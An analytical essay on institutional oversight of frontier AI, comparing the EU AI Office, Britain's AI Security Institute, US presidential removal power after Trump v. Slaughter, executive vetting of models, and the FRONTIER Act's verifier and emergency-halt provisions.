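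Letting developers propose their own risk limits first is defensible, because in 2025 nobody had good enough measurements to set a single limit for every model, and companies know more than the Office about their own tests. The danger is that the Office will come to treat the industry's typical limit as the legal standard, so that companies rather than officials decide how much risk the public accepts.

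### Why there is no independent agency

The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 called for an AI Office set up as an independent body with its own legal personality, though with mostly advisory and coordinating tasks. The final law gave the Office's powers to the Commission instead. One obstacle to a strong agency is the Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company that won a case in the EU's highest court in 1958. The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market had let private bodies in Brussels manage a levy on scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court can review, but not broad discretion, because that would shift responsibility for political choices to a body that the treaties had not made responsible for them.

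Later judgments softened the doctrine but kept it. In 2014 the Court let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions for doing so. In 2024 the Court held that shareholders could not sue the EU board that had arranged the sale of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular, to its rival Santander. The Court reasoned that the Commission's endorsement gave the board's scheme its legal force, so the shareholders should have challenged the Commission's decision.

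The Meroni doctrine still leaves room for expert agencies. The European aviation agency certifies aircraft designs itself by applying detailed technical standards. For many new medicines, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the Commission grants the authorisation. An AI agency could therefore test a model for dangerous capabilities on its own authority. Deciding whether Europe should accept a somewhat dangerous model would require the kind of discretion that the doctrine restricts, unless legislators first wrote a fairly precise standard.

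National governments are another obstacle. In January 2026, Italy, Germany and others resisted a plan to give the Office a larger role in enforcing the AI Act, arguing that it would undermine their own regulators (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*). They would be no more willing to give those powers to a new agency.

### The case for independence and the reply

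Critics usually complain that the Commission has too many jobs. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, point out that it writes digital laws, enforces them, and negotiates trade and security with the governments whose companies it polices. Zenner works for Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament. Zenner and Koomen cite reports that the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while Washington was threatening tariffs, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a fine for Google in early 2026. One EU official admitted to reporters that the bloc might be reluctant to use its full powers on American AI companies.

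Members of Parliament differ on how independent the Office should be. Benifei has asked for "operational independence", along with more staff and political backing. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian socialist, wants to turn the Office into a full European agency, according to 24 Chasa's *Вигенин*. Zenner and Koomen would start with a forum of existing regulators in 2027. In the 2028–2034 budget period, they would convert an agency that now runs EU health and digital funding into one that can investigate and fine technology companies. The conversion would need new legislation because current rules bar such agencies from tasks involving political discretion.

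The evidence of political interference is mixed. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Pressure from Washington may therefore delay decisions more often than it prevents them. But delay matters more with AI than with search engines, because a model may be obsolete by the time a two-year investigation ends.

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that withdrawing a model used by millions of Europeans would be a political decision, and that somebody should be accountable for it. Parliament approves each new Commission, questions its members and can dismiss all of them together by a two-thirds vote, but it has no such power over the director of an agency. An independent agency might also resist pressure from Washington and then make a bad decision that no politician could correct.

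This reply is right in principle but overstates Parliament's control. Dismissing the entire Commission is too drastic a response to one badly handled AI case, and three attempts to dismiss it over other matters failed in 2025. Even Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, could do little more than say on a podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The division of responsibilities used for medicines would suit AI better than either extreme. An agency with protected staff and budget could test models and publish its findings, and the Commission could decide how to respond and give its reasons. If the Commission then delayed acting on a dangerous result for the sake of a trade deal, Parliament and the public would at least know about the result.

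### Britain's institute and the call for a regulator

Britain, by contrast, has an expert public body with no statutory powers. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the technology ministry, so a minister answers to Parliament for it, but developers work with it voluntarily. If its scientists found that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen, they could tell the developer and the minister, but no regulator has a general power to stop the release.

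The British government has held that existing regulators can handle AI. At least 13 have some responsibility for it, and the three that gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 have no power to refuse a new AI product, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Several backbenchers have tried to change this with private members' bills, which seldom become law without the government's support. In November 2023 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes proposed an AI Authority that would look for gaps between the existing regulators and make sure each took account of AI, but would not license models itself. His bill passed the House of Lords but lapsed when the 2024 election was called, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence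 Security Bill as the latest of these bills.

The Joint Committee, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, went further than Holmes on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that could set codes of practice and punish companies. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, the body could test systems before sale and withdraw risky ones, and high-risk systems might need approval before release. The committee also wanted to ban some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. It left the details to a consultation, which would give the public a say on risk before the regulator existed.

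At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, for which she said no developed country would do without a regulator. The existing regulators preferred a coordinating body. They argued, much as Thierer and Chilson had in the United States, that the people who understand a sector should regulate AI in it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said its most serious problem was money, since its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, a 35% cut in real terms.

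Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different risks. An equality regulator with a larger budget would probably deal with a biased hiring tool better than a new central body would, but it could do nothing about a frontier model that helps people attack power stations. The most useful first step for Britain, narrower than the committee's plan, would be for Parliament to give the AI Security Institute the right to test frontier models before release and give a minister the power to delay a release based on a published finding. Britain has no Meroni doctrine to prevent this, and Parliament could do it through an ordinary statute.

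The government was due to reply to the committee by 14 November 2026. In an article dated 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues still described the reply as expected.

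## Presidential control of regulators and federal vetting without a statute, 2025–2026

Europe's AI Office answers to a commissioner and Britain's institute to a minister. Americans who wanted an expert regulator usually hoped it would be more independent of politicians. For most of a century, Congress could provide that independence by making the heads of some agencies hard to dismiss. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court took away nearly all of that power in *Trump v. Slaughter*. By then the White House had also begun vetting frontier models itself, without a statute setting out how.

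### How commissioners were protected from 1935

Congress created the first modern independent agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887. It used a similar design in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The FTC's five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the 1914 law, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

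President Franklin Roosevelt tested that rule in 1933 by firing William Humphrey, a Republican commissioner two years into his term, without giving cause. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to north-western timber companies that the FTC had investigated, and he had called the commission a "bureaucracy gone insane". He died soon after the firing, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

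In 1926, in a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that a president may remove executive officers at will. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate, holding that this rule did not apply to FTC commissioners because the agency's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The FTC filled in the details of a law for Congress and heard cases much as a court does.

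Within weeks the House added the same protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress later extended it to dozens of other agencies. In 1937 a committee that Roosevelt had appointed complained of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. The protection also seems to have made Congress more willing to delegate broad authority, since legislators who would not have given it to the president would give it to a commission he could not easily control.

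Over the following decades the Supreme Court came to doubt the reasoning but did not overturn the result. In 1988 it acknowledged that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as executive to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the protection to new kinds of agency. In 2025 it let President Trump keep two dismissed officials out of their jobs while they sued.

### The order of February 2025

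On 18 February 2025, before the courts had settled how much control a president has over independent agencies, Trump signed Executive Order 14215. It required those agencies to send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that already reviewed other agencies' drafts. The president's budget office was to set performance standards for the agencies' heads and review the agencies' spending. Each agency had to have a White House liaison, and its staff had to follow the president's and the attorney general's readings of the law. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

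If an independent AI commission proposed the ten-point limit in the imaginary testing rule, its draft would go to the White House before the public saw it, and the reviewers could press for 30 points. A 1993 order governing these reviews requires the agency to identify afterward the changes the reviewers requested, so outsiders could at least find out who had raised the number. The commission would still have to defend the 30-point limit in court with evidence.

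A later president could cancel the order with a signature. *Slaughter* will be much harder to undo, because it rests on the Constitution.

### The ruling in Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and accused neither of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, but lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

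Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and must therefore be able to dismiss the people who do it for him. He found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, judges companies in its own proceedings, and sues them in federal court, sometimes for billions of dollars. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

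Strictly, the decision concerns only the FTC. But Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and an agency that tested models, refused licences and fined developers would do that routinely. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure.

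Roberts defended this as more democratic. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge tends to hide faults. He also doubted that independence had ever produced government by experts, because commissioners who are free of the president still need money from Congress and so become more obedient to it. On this point he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters.

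The accountability argument for presidential control is stronger for large, visible decisions than for routine ones. If a regulator approved a model that then caused a disaster, voters would blame the president even if he didn't control the regulator, so it seems fair to give him control. But voters are less able to hold him accountable for routine decisions, because they have one vote every four years on wars, taxes and everything else, and a president in his second term cannot run again. A company seeking a licence would also have to win over only the president, rather than three of five commissioners.

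Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that accountability to the president has value, but said stability and impartiality do too. She argued that presidents already had plenty of influence, since they chose the FTC's chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who had actually neglected the job. The commission's priorities also changed noticeably from one administration to the next. In her view, the protection prevented a president from turning an agency against his enemies or using it to favour his allies.

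She also had a democratic argument of her own, that six judges had ended an arrangement chosen by elected politicians. The Constitution has no provision on removing officials apart from impeachment, and Congress and more than a dozen presidents had filled that gap by creating independent agencies. Roberts replied that Congress and a president cannot agree to give away a power that the Constitution assigns to later presidents.

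Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote a separate opinion that should worry anyone drafting an AI law. He pointed out that Congress gave independent agencies the power to make rules and decide disputes as well as enforce statutes, and that the president now controls all of that work. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House. It might survive one agency's investigation, but then face a hostile rule from another and prosecution for a crime defined by a third. An AI developer that had quarrelled with the president could be in the same position.

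Congress can't easily take these powers back, because the president can veto a bill that tries to. So Gorsuch wants the Court to limit what Congress may delegate, but no other justice joined his opinion. If the Court moved toward his view, a statute that let an AI agency choose the tolerated level of risk would be less secure than the older air-pollution ruling suggests.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

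On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook could keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her dismissal. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump said he was dismissing Cook because of an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

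Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. He held that Cook was entitled to see the evidence against her and to answer it before the president decided. He also thought that "cause" must be substantial, judged partly by how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it bears on the job. Otherwise any mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted on interest rates. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true or whether it would amount to cause.

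The majority also upheld the protection, although the administration had not challenged it. It relied on the history of the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second, chartered in 1816. Both were run by directors who did not answer to the president, because the founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin a bank's credit. In the Court's view, the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) treats the constitutional question as still open, which seems too cautious because the opinion answers it directly, though in an interim ruling.

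Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The reason for protecting a central bank would apply quite well to an AI regulator. People need to believe that a model passed because it was safe, not because its maker had supported the president. But the exception depends on a predecessor from the founding era, and it is hard to think of one for a body that tests software. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority offered little in reply beyond the history.

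Congress could not safely avoid the rule in *Slaughter* by putting an AI office inside the Federal Reserve. For now, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) counts the Federal Reserve as the only exception to that rule, but Sotomayor asks in her dissent what happens to the exception when Congress gives the bank functions that its predecessors never had.

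### What an AI commission could keep

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed an AI commission modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear commission's five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and by statute the president may dismiss them only for cause. Justice Sotomayor named the nuclear commission among the agencies that will probably come under full presidential control.

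In 2025, President Trump acted as if he already controlled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May he ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its Democratic members, without giving a cause. An AI commission modeled on it would have the same formal structure, but its members would keep their jobs only as long as the president wished.

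Congress could still write other protections into the law, of which fixed terms are now the weakest. A fixed term still sets the date when a commissioner must leave or win reappointment, but it no longer gives the commissioner a right to stay until then.

A party-balance rule constrains the president slightly more, because it limits whom he may appoint, though not whom he may dismiss. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), a president can now remove the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC. But he cannot fill those seats with members of his own party, and the Senate must confirm anyone he nominates.

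Party balance is more useful if the commission cannot act without members of both parties. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes. If the AI commission needed four of five votes to act, and a president dismissed the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not act.

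How much that would deter him depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If developers needed its approval before releasing a model, a paralysed commission would keep every new model off the market, and the companies would soon ask the White House to fill the seats. If developers could release a model unless the commission objected in time, as drug companies could between 1938 and 1962, paralysis would suit a president who wanted no regulation. A four-vote requirement would therefore protect the public only if developers also needed approval before release. The four-vote requirement would also slow the commission even when nobody was sabotaging it.

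Independent funding would help protect an AI commission from Congress, but not from the president. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget without asking Congress, and an AI commission could be funded by a levy fixed in law. The president would still choose the people who spent the money, and under the 2025 order his budget office can adjust how independent agencies' funds are released.

### Staff and published findings

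Most of the people who run an agency's tests are civil servants, whom the law protects from dismissal without good reason. The majority in *Slaughter* did not address them. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and could be read to weaken their protection, although other precedents still support that protection.

Presidents can also shrink the protected group. The law does not cover jobs that involve making or advocating policy, and Gorsuch notes that a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands of posts into that category. The old distinction between assessing a risk and deciding how much of it to tolerate therefore has some new legal value. A scientist who reports that 14% of volunteers succeeded with a model and 6% without it has made no policy, but one who also advises that ten percentage points is the right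 limit arguably has, and might lose protection for doing so. Congress could separate the two jobs and describe the measurement posts as technical in the statute itself.

The duty to publish is probably the strongest protection left. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for how agencies use their powers. A statute could require the commission to publish the trial results, the staff's recommendation and its reasons for any departure from that recommendation before a licence took effect. The president could dismiss the commissioners, but their successors would be under the same duty, and a court could set aside a licence that ignored it. In 2013 a judge was able to reverse the health secretary's decision on emergency contraception largely because the record showed what the FDA's scientists had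 concluded. But a president who didn't mind the criticism could still have the model approved, as long as his officials gave lawful reasons.

Congress can keep a body entirely outside the president's control only by giving it no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and earlier cases treat investigating and informing as such work. The Government Accountability Office is already a body of this kind, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term.

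A similar office could test any model that a developer submitted and publish its findings. It would closely resemble the robotics commission that Calo proposed in 2014, which also had no enforcement powers. Requiring companies to submit their models would be legally riskier, since the office would then be carrying out a mandate against a private party. The office could not refuse a release, so the decision would stay with the president's appointees, but they would have to make it in light of a finding they had not written.

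### Vetting without a statute

While legislators argued about commissions, the executive branch started to act alone. In May 2026, administration officials talked about reviewing frontier models the way the FDA reviews drugs. The June executive order was milder, providing for a period of government access to models that was voluntary for developers and disclaiming any intention to create a licence.

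The disclaimer was legally prudent. An executive order directs the president's own officials, and it can impose duties on a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him the power. Congress had passed no law requiring anyone to have a model approved.

Export controls do rest on an act of Congress, a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad or passes them to foreigners. In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic, citing cybersecurity concerns, and the public lost access to the company's models for nearly three weeks. Controls aimed at foreigners can easily cut off Americans too, because a company that sells to the public online seldom knows its customers' nationality.

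The 2018 law exempts most of what the Commerce Department does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials do not have to publish a proposed rule or answer comments, and a company cannot sue on the usual ground that a decision was arbitrary. It can still argue that the department exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. Under a testing law like the hypothetical one, the government would have had to show Anthropic a standard, a measurement and a reason.

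The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, called the result "de facto licensing". The phrase is fair for the weeks when Anthropic had to wait for the government. It is less accurate for the whole industry, because other developers could still decline to give access under the June order. But they had seen what the government could do to Anthropic, so a request for voluntary access would have been harder to refuse than the order's terms implied.

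Londoño, of Cato, objected from the opposite side because he would rather have no approval process at all. He and the Center for American Progress disagree about how much regulation there should be, but both complaints apply to a power that officials can use without rules set by Congress. Londoño fears that officials would punish companies the government dislikes. That concern holds even if no official misbehaves in a particular case, because if the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company was punished or was really dangerous.

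The administration argues that it has not created a licence, since its order disclaims one, access is voluntary, and the export controls responded to a specific cybersecurity concern. This argument has some merit. Congress had years to write a procedure and did not. The episode lasted about three weeks, while a new rule takes at least two months even if the agency drafts it in a day. If a model could help people break into hospitals or power stations, few voters would want officials to wait for a comment period to end.

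That is a good argument for an emergency power, but such a power can have limits. For example, a statute could let the government hold back a model for 21 days, then require it either to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge or to let the company release the model. The FRONTIER Act has a clause that would bind the president. Without such a limit, the length of the wait depends on how long officials remain worried and how well the company gets on with them.

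### CAISSI and the September accord

The government's specialists in testing frontier models work at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It has always been small. In 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, a tiny fraction of the FDA's budget for medical products. It also has vacancies and unpublished reports, and its reporting line runs to the White House.

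An understaffed centre has to rely on developers' own test results, as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's. The centre can reasonably report to the White House, since an elected official should decide what to do about a dangerous model. But when its reports are also unpublished, only the people who decide how to respond see the findings, and nobody else can compare the findings with the response. If the centre had found Anthropic's models no more dangerous than a rival's, the public would have no way to know.

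Congress could correct that without creating a new agency or fighting over who may dismiss its head. It could require CAISSI to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and send the full version to the relevant committees. The president could still ignore the findings, but the public would have a summary of them.

The administration has so far preferred agreements with AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

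An outside auditor has some value, particularly if it reports to directors whom shareholders can sue. The accord's greatest weaknesses, which the California schemes shared, are that a company can legally withhold its auditor's conclusions and that no defined level of danger would require it to hold back a model. Nvidia also benefits when the other companies train more models, because it sells chips to most of them.

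In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton can see classified evidence about what foreign governments and hackers are doing with AI, though his agencies work mostly in secret. He serves at the president's pleasure, as Khanna's commissioners would. But a commission set up by Congress would have a statute defining what it may refuse, and a company or a citizen could cite that statute in court.

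## The bills before Congress, 2025 to December 2026

Between September 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress, officials and AI companies proposed about a dozen plans for federal oversight of frontier models. Congress has enacted none of them. Several would require published safety plans and outside checks, and they differ mainly over who could stop a model and who could dismiss that person.

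### Tests, audits and fines

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing AI developers in 2023 but had dropped the licence by September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Anyone using more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including the model's code and weights. Developers who released such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

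The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. If a model helped 20% of amateurs complete the dangerous task, compared with 6% without it, the developer would get a worrying report but could still release the model. The Energy Secretary would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress would then decide whether officials should be able to refuse a model. This is a reasonable division of work between experts and elected members, but it leaves the public exposed to dangerous models while Congress decides. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

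The largest House proposal relied on private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan. Licensed auditors would check every six months whether the companies were following their plans. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

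The draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law and given it $300 million over three years, about ten times as much per year as Congress allowed it in 2024. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, and its standards would be voluntary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft relied mainly on fines for enforcement. Its list of defined terms does not include "imminent catastrophic risk", the phrase the sponsors later used as the basis for a power to halt a model.

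OpenAI had published its own blueprint two days before the draft came out. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists "reverse federalism" as the blueprint's first proposal, meaning that Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. California and New York leave developers to judge their own models, so a federal law copied from theirs would too. Copying the states lets Congress see how a law works before adopting it, but California's had been in force for only five months.

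### A self-regulator on the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In July 2026, news reports described a Treasury Department version of the idea. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them.

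The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without a government decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market on its own authority would face the same objection, so a federal official would probably have to confirm each refusal.

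Hassabis's proposal for a single private body has two advantages. The body would not be bound by government pay scales, which have made it hard for Europe's AI Office to hire. Developers also could not switch to a more lenient body, as they could under Clark and Hadfield's proposal for competing private regulators.

The main weakness is the small number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000, so no single broker's fees or opinions matter much to it, but a frontier AI body might have five or six, each paying a large share of its costs and employing many of the people it would want to hire. Brokers' customers also complain when they lose money, which gives the SEC some idea of whether FINRA is doing its job, whereas an AI body could be lax for years before anyone outside noticed.

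The SEC can remove a FINRA director only after a hearing, and only for misconduct such as a wilful violation of the law. Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the SEC's own commissioners without giving a reason. A private AI regulator on this model might therefore be better protected from the White House than a public one, unless the courts extend the reasoning in *Slaughter* to private bodies with legal powers.

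### Who judges a model under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills that carried most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

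Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its size:

| Developer | Test, over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
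| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

Under the revenue tests, a laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing would not count as "large", so it would need no framework, auditor or verifier. The drafters presumably wanted to spare start-ups, but the tests can also exempt a company that keeps its models to itself, and the public can't see how such a company uses them. The laboratory would still have to report incidents, and officials could still halt its models.

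A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, including minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without the Senate's consent, although the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill contains nothing on dismissal, so the Secretary could also remove the under secretary at will. That power probably makes the appointment lawful. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the health secretary to appoint a panel of medical experts because he could dismiss its members and review their recommendations.

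An essay on the LessWrong forum, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office's only basis in the bill is a single line in the definitions. The bill funds the registry through fees but authorises no other money. Congress could add money later in its annual spending bills, but the office would need staff at once because it has to license verifiers and write three sets of rules within 180 days.

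The under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Yet the same provision requires the official to set it at the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the under secretary could not do so even with strong evidence that a smaller model was dangerous. Allowing changes in both directions, but requiring any reduction to go to Congress before it takes effect, would fix this without giving the official unlimited discretion.

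The 10^26 figure avoids ambiguity over "training" by including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. However, the threshold clause mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably read this as the twelfth definition, but a company fighting an expensive rule might still contest the reference.

### What a verifier can make a company do

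The under secretary may license a verifier only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The under secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier stops being independent or its methods become obsolete. The verifier also loses its licence if models it has passed prove inadequately safe, unless it warned the developer of the fault and was ignored. California's SB 813 has no such penalty for passing unsafe models, so verifiers have a stronger reason to be strict under the FRONTIER Act.

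Suppose a very large developer's framework sets a limit of 30 points, and its new model shows a gap of 14 points in the volunteer trial. The developer has kept to its own framework, but the verifier must judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it concludes that the safeguards are too weak. It sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to give an opinion on the answer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

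If the developer replies that it intends to do very little, the government has few options. The bill's fines cover a developer that refuses access, hides information or fails to respond, but they don't clearly cover one that responds and then declines to follow the advice. The under secretary must write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might cover such a developer, but the phrase could refer only to corrections by verifiers. If the rules don't cover it, the government must wait until it can call the risk imminent.

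Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes private verification, praised the bill but asked for this change. It wants officials to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism seems right. The simplest fix would let the under secretary order a developer to carry out a verifier's recommendation, with a right of appeal to a court.

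The developer still chooses and pays its verifier, though the under secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules and can demand a further assessment to check the findings, similar to the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Victims would get less help, because the bill makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could lose only its licence. The sponsors may fear that no insurer would cover a verifier against a billion-dollar disaster, and that nobody would therefore apply for a licence.

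### An emergency order, day by day

Only the Commerce Secretary could order a halt. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but need not follow the advice. An order could cover a model's development, release or internal use, or only part of these, such as access by a particular group of customers. It would normally cover modified versions of the model too. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

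The Secretary can serve a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. Once the order is served, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence and disclose the information behind the order. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, holds the hearing, and the decision must come within 30 days of the request.

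The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. It lapses sooner if the developer asks for a hearing early, because it ends a week after the hearing decision. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of the facts. If the Secretary does so on 14 April, the final order lasts 90 days, until 13 July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding on the current facts for each renewal.

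No court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except to hear a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on 15 April, no court would ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the model stays halted during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

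Forty-five days is more than twice as long as the public lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The developer would at least know the reason for the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals, but not provisional ones. A shorter first period, or an early hearing before a judge on whether there was any evidence, would do little harm to the government's case and would discourage orders issued for other reasons.

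Judges would also have to decide how early the Secretary may act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On a literal reading, a risk is "present" as soon as it exists, even if the harm is years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would give the Secretary's interpretation only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

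The bill requires a final order to include a technical assessment that applies any relevant methods the Secretary has published. If the Secretary has published none, the bill requires no assessment, which gives a Secretary who wants fewer constraints a reason not to publish.

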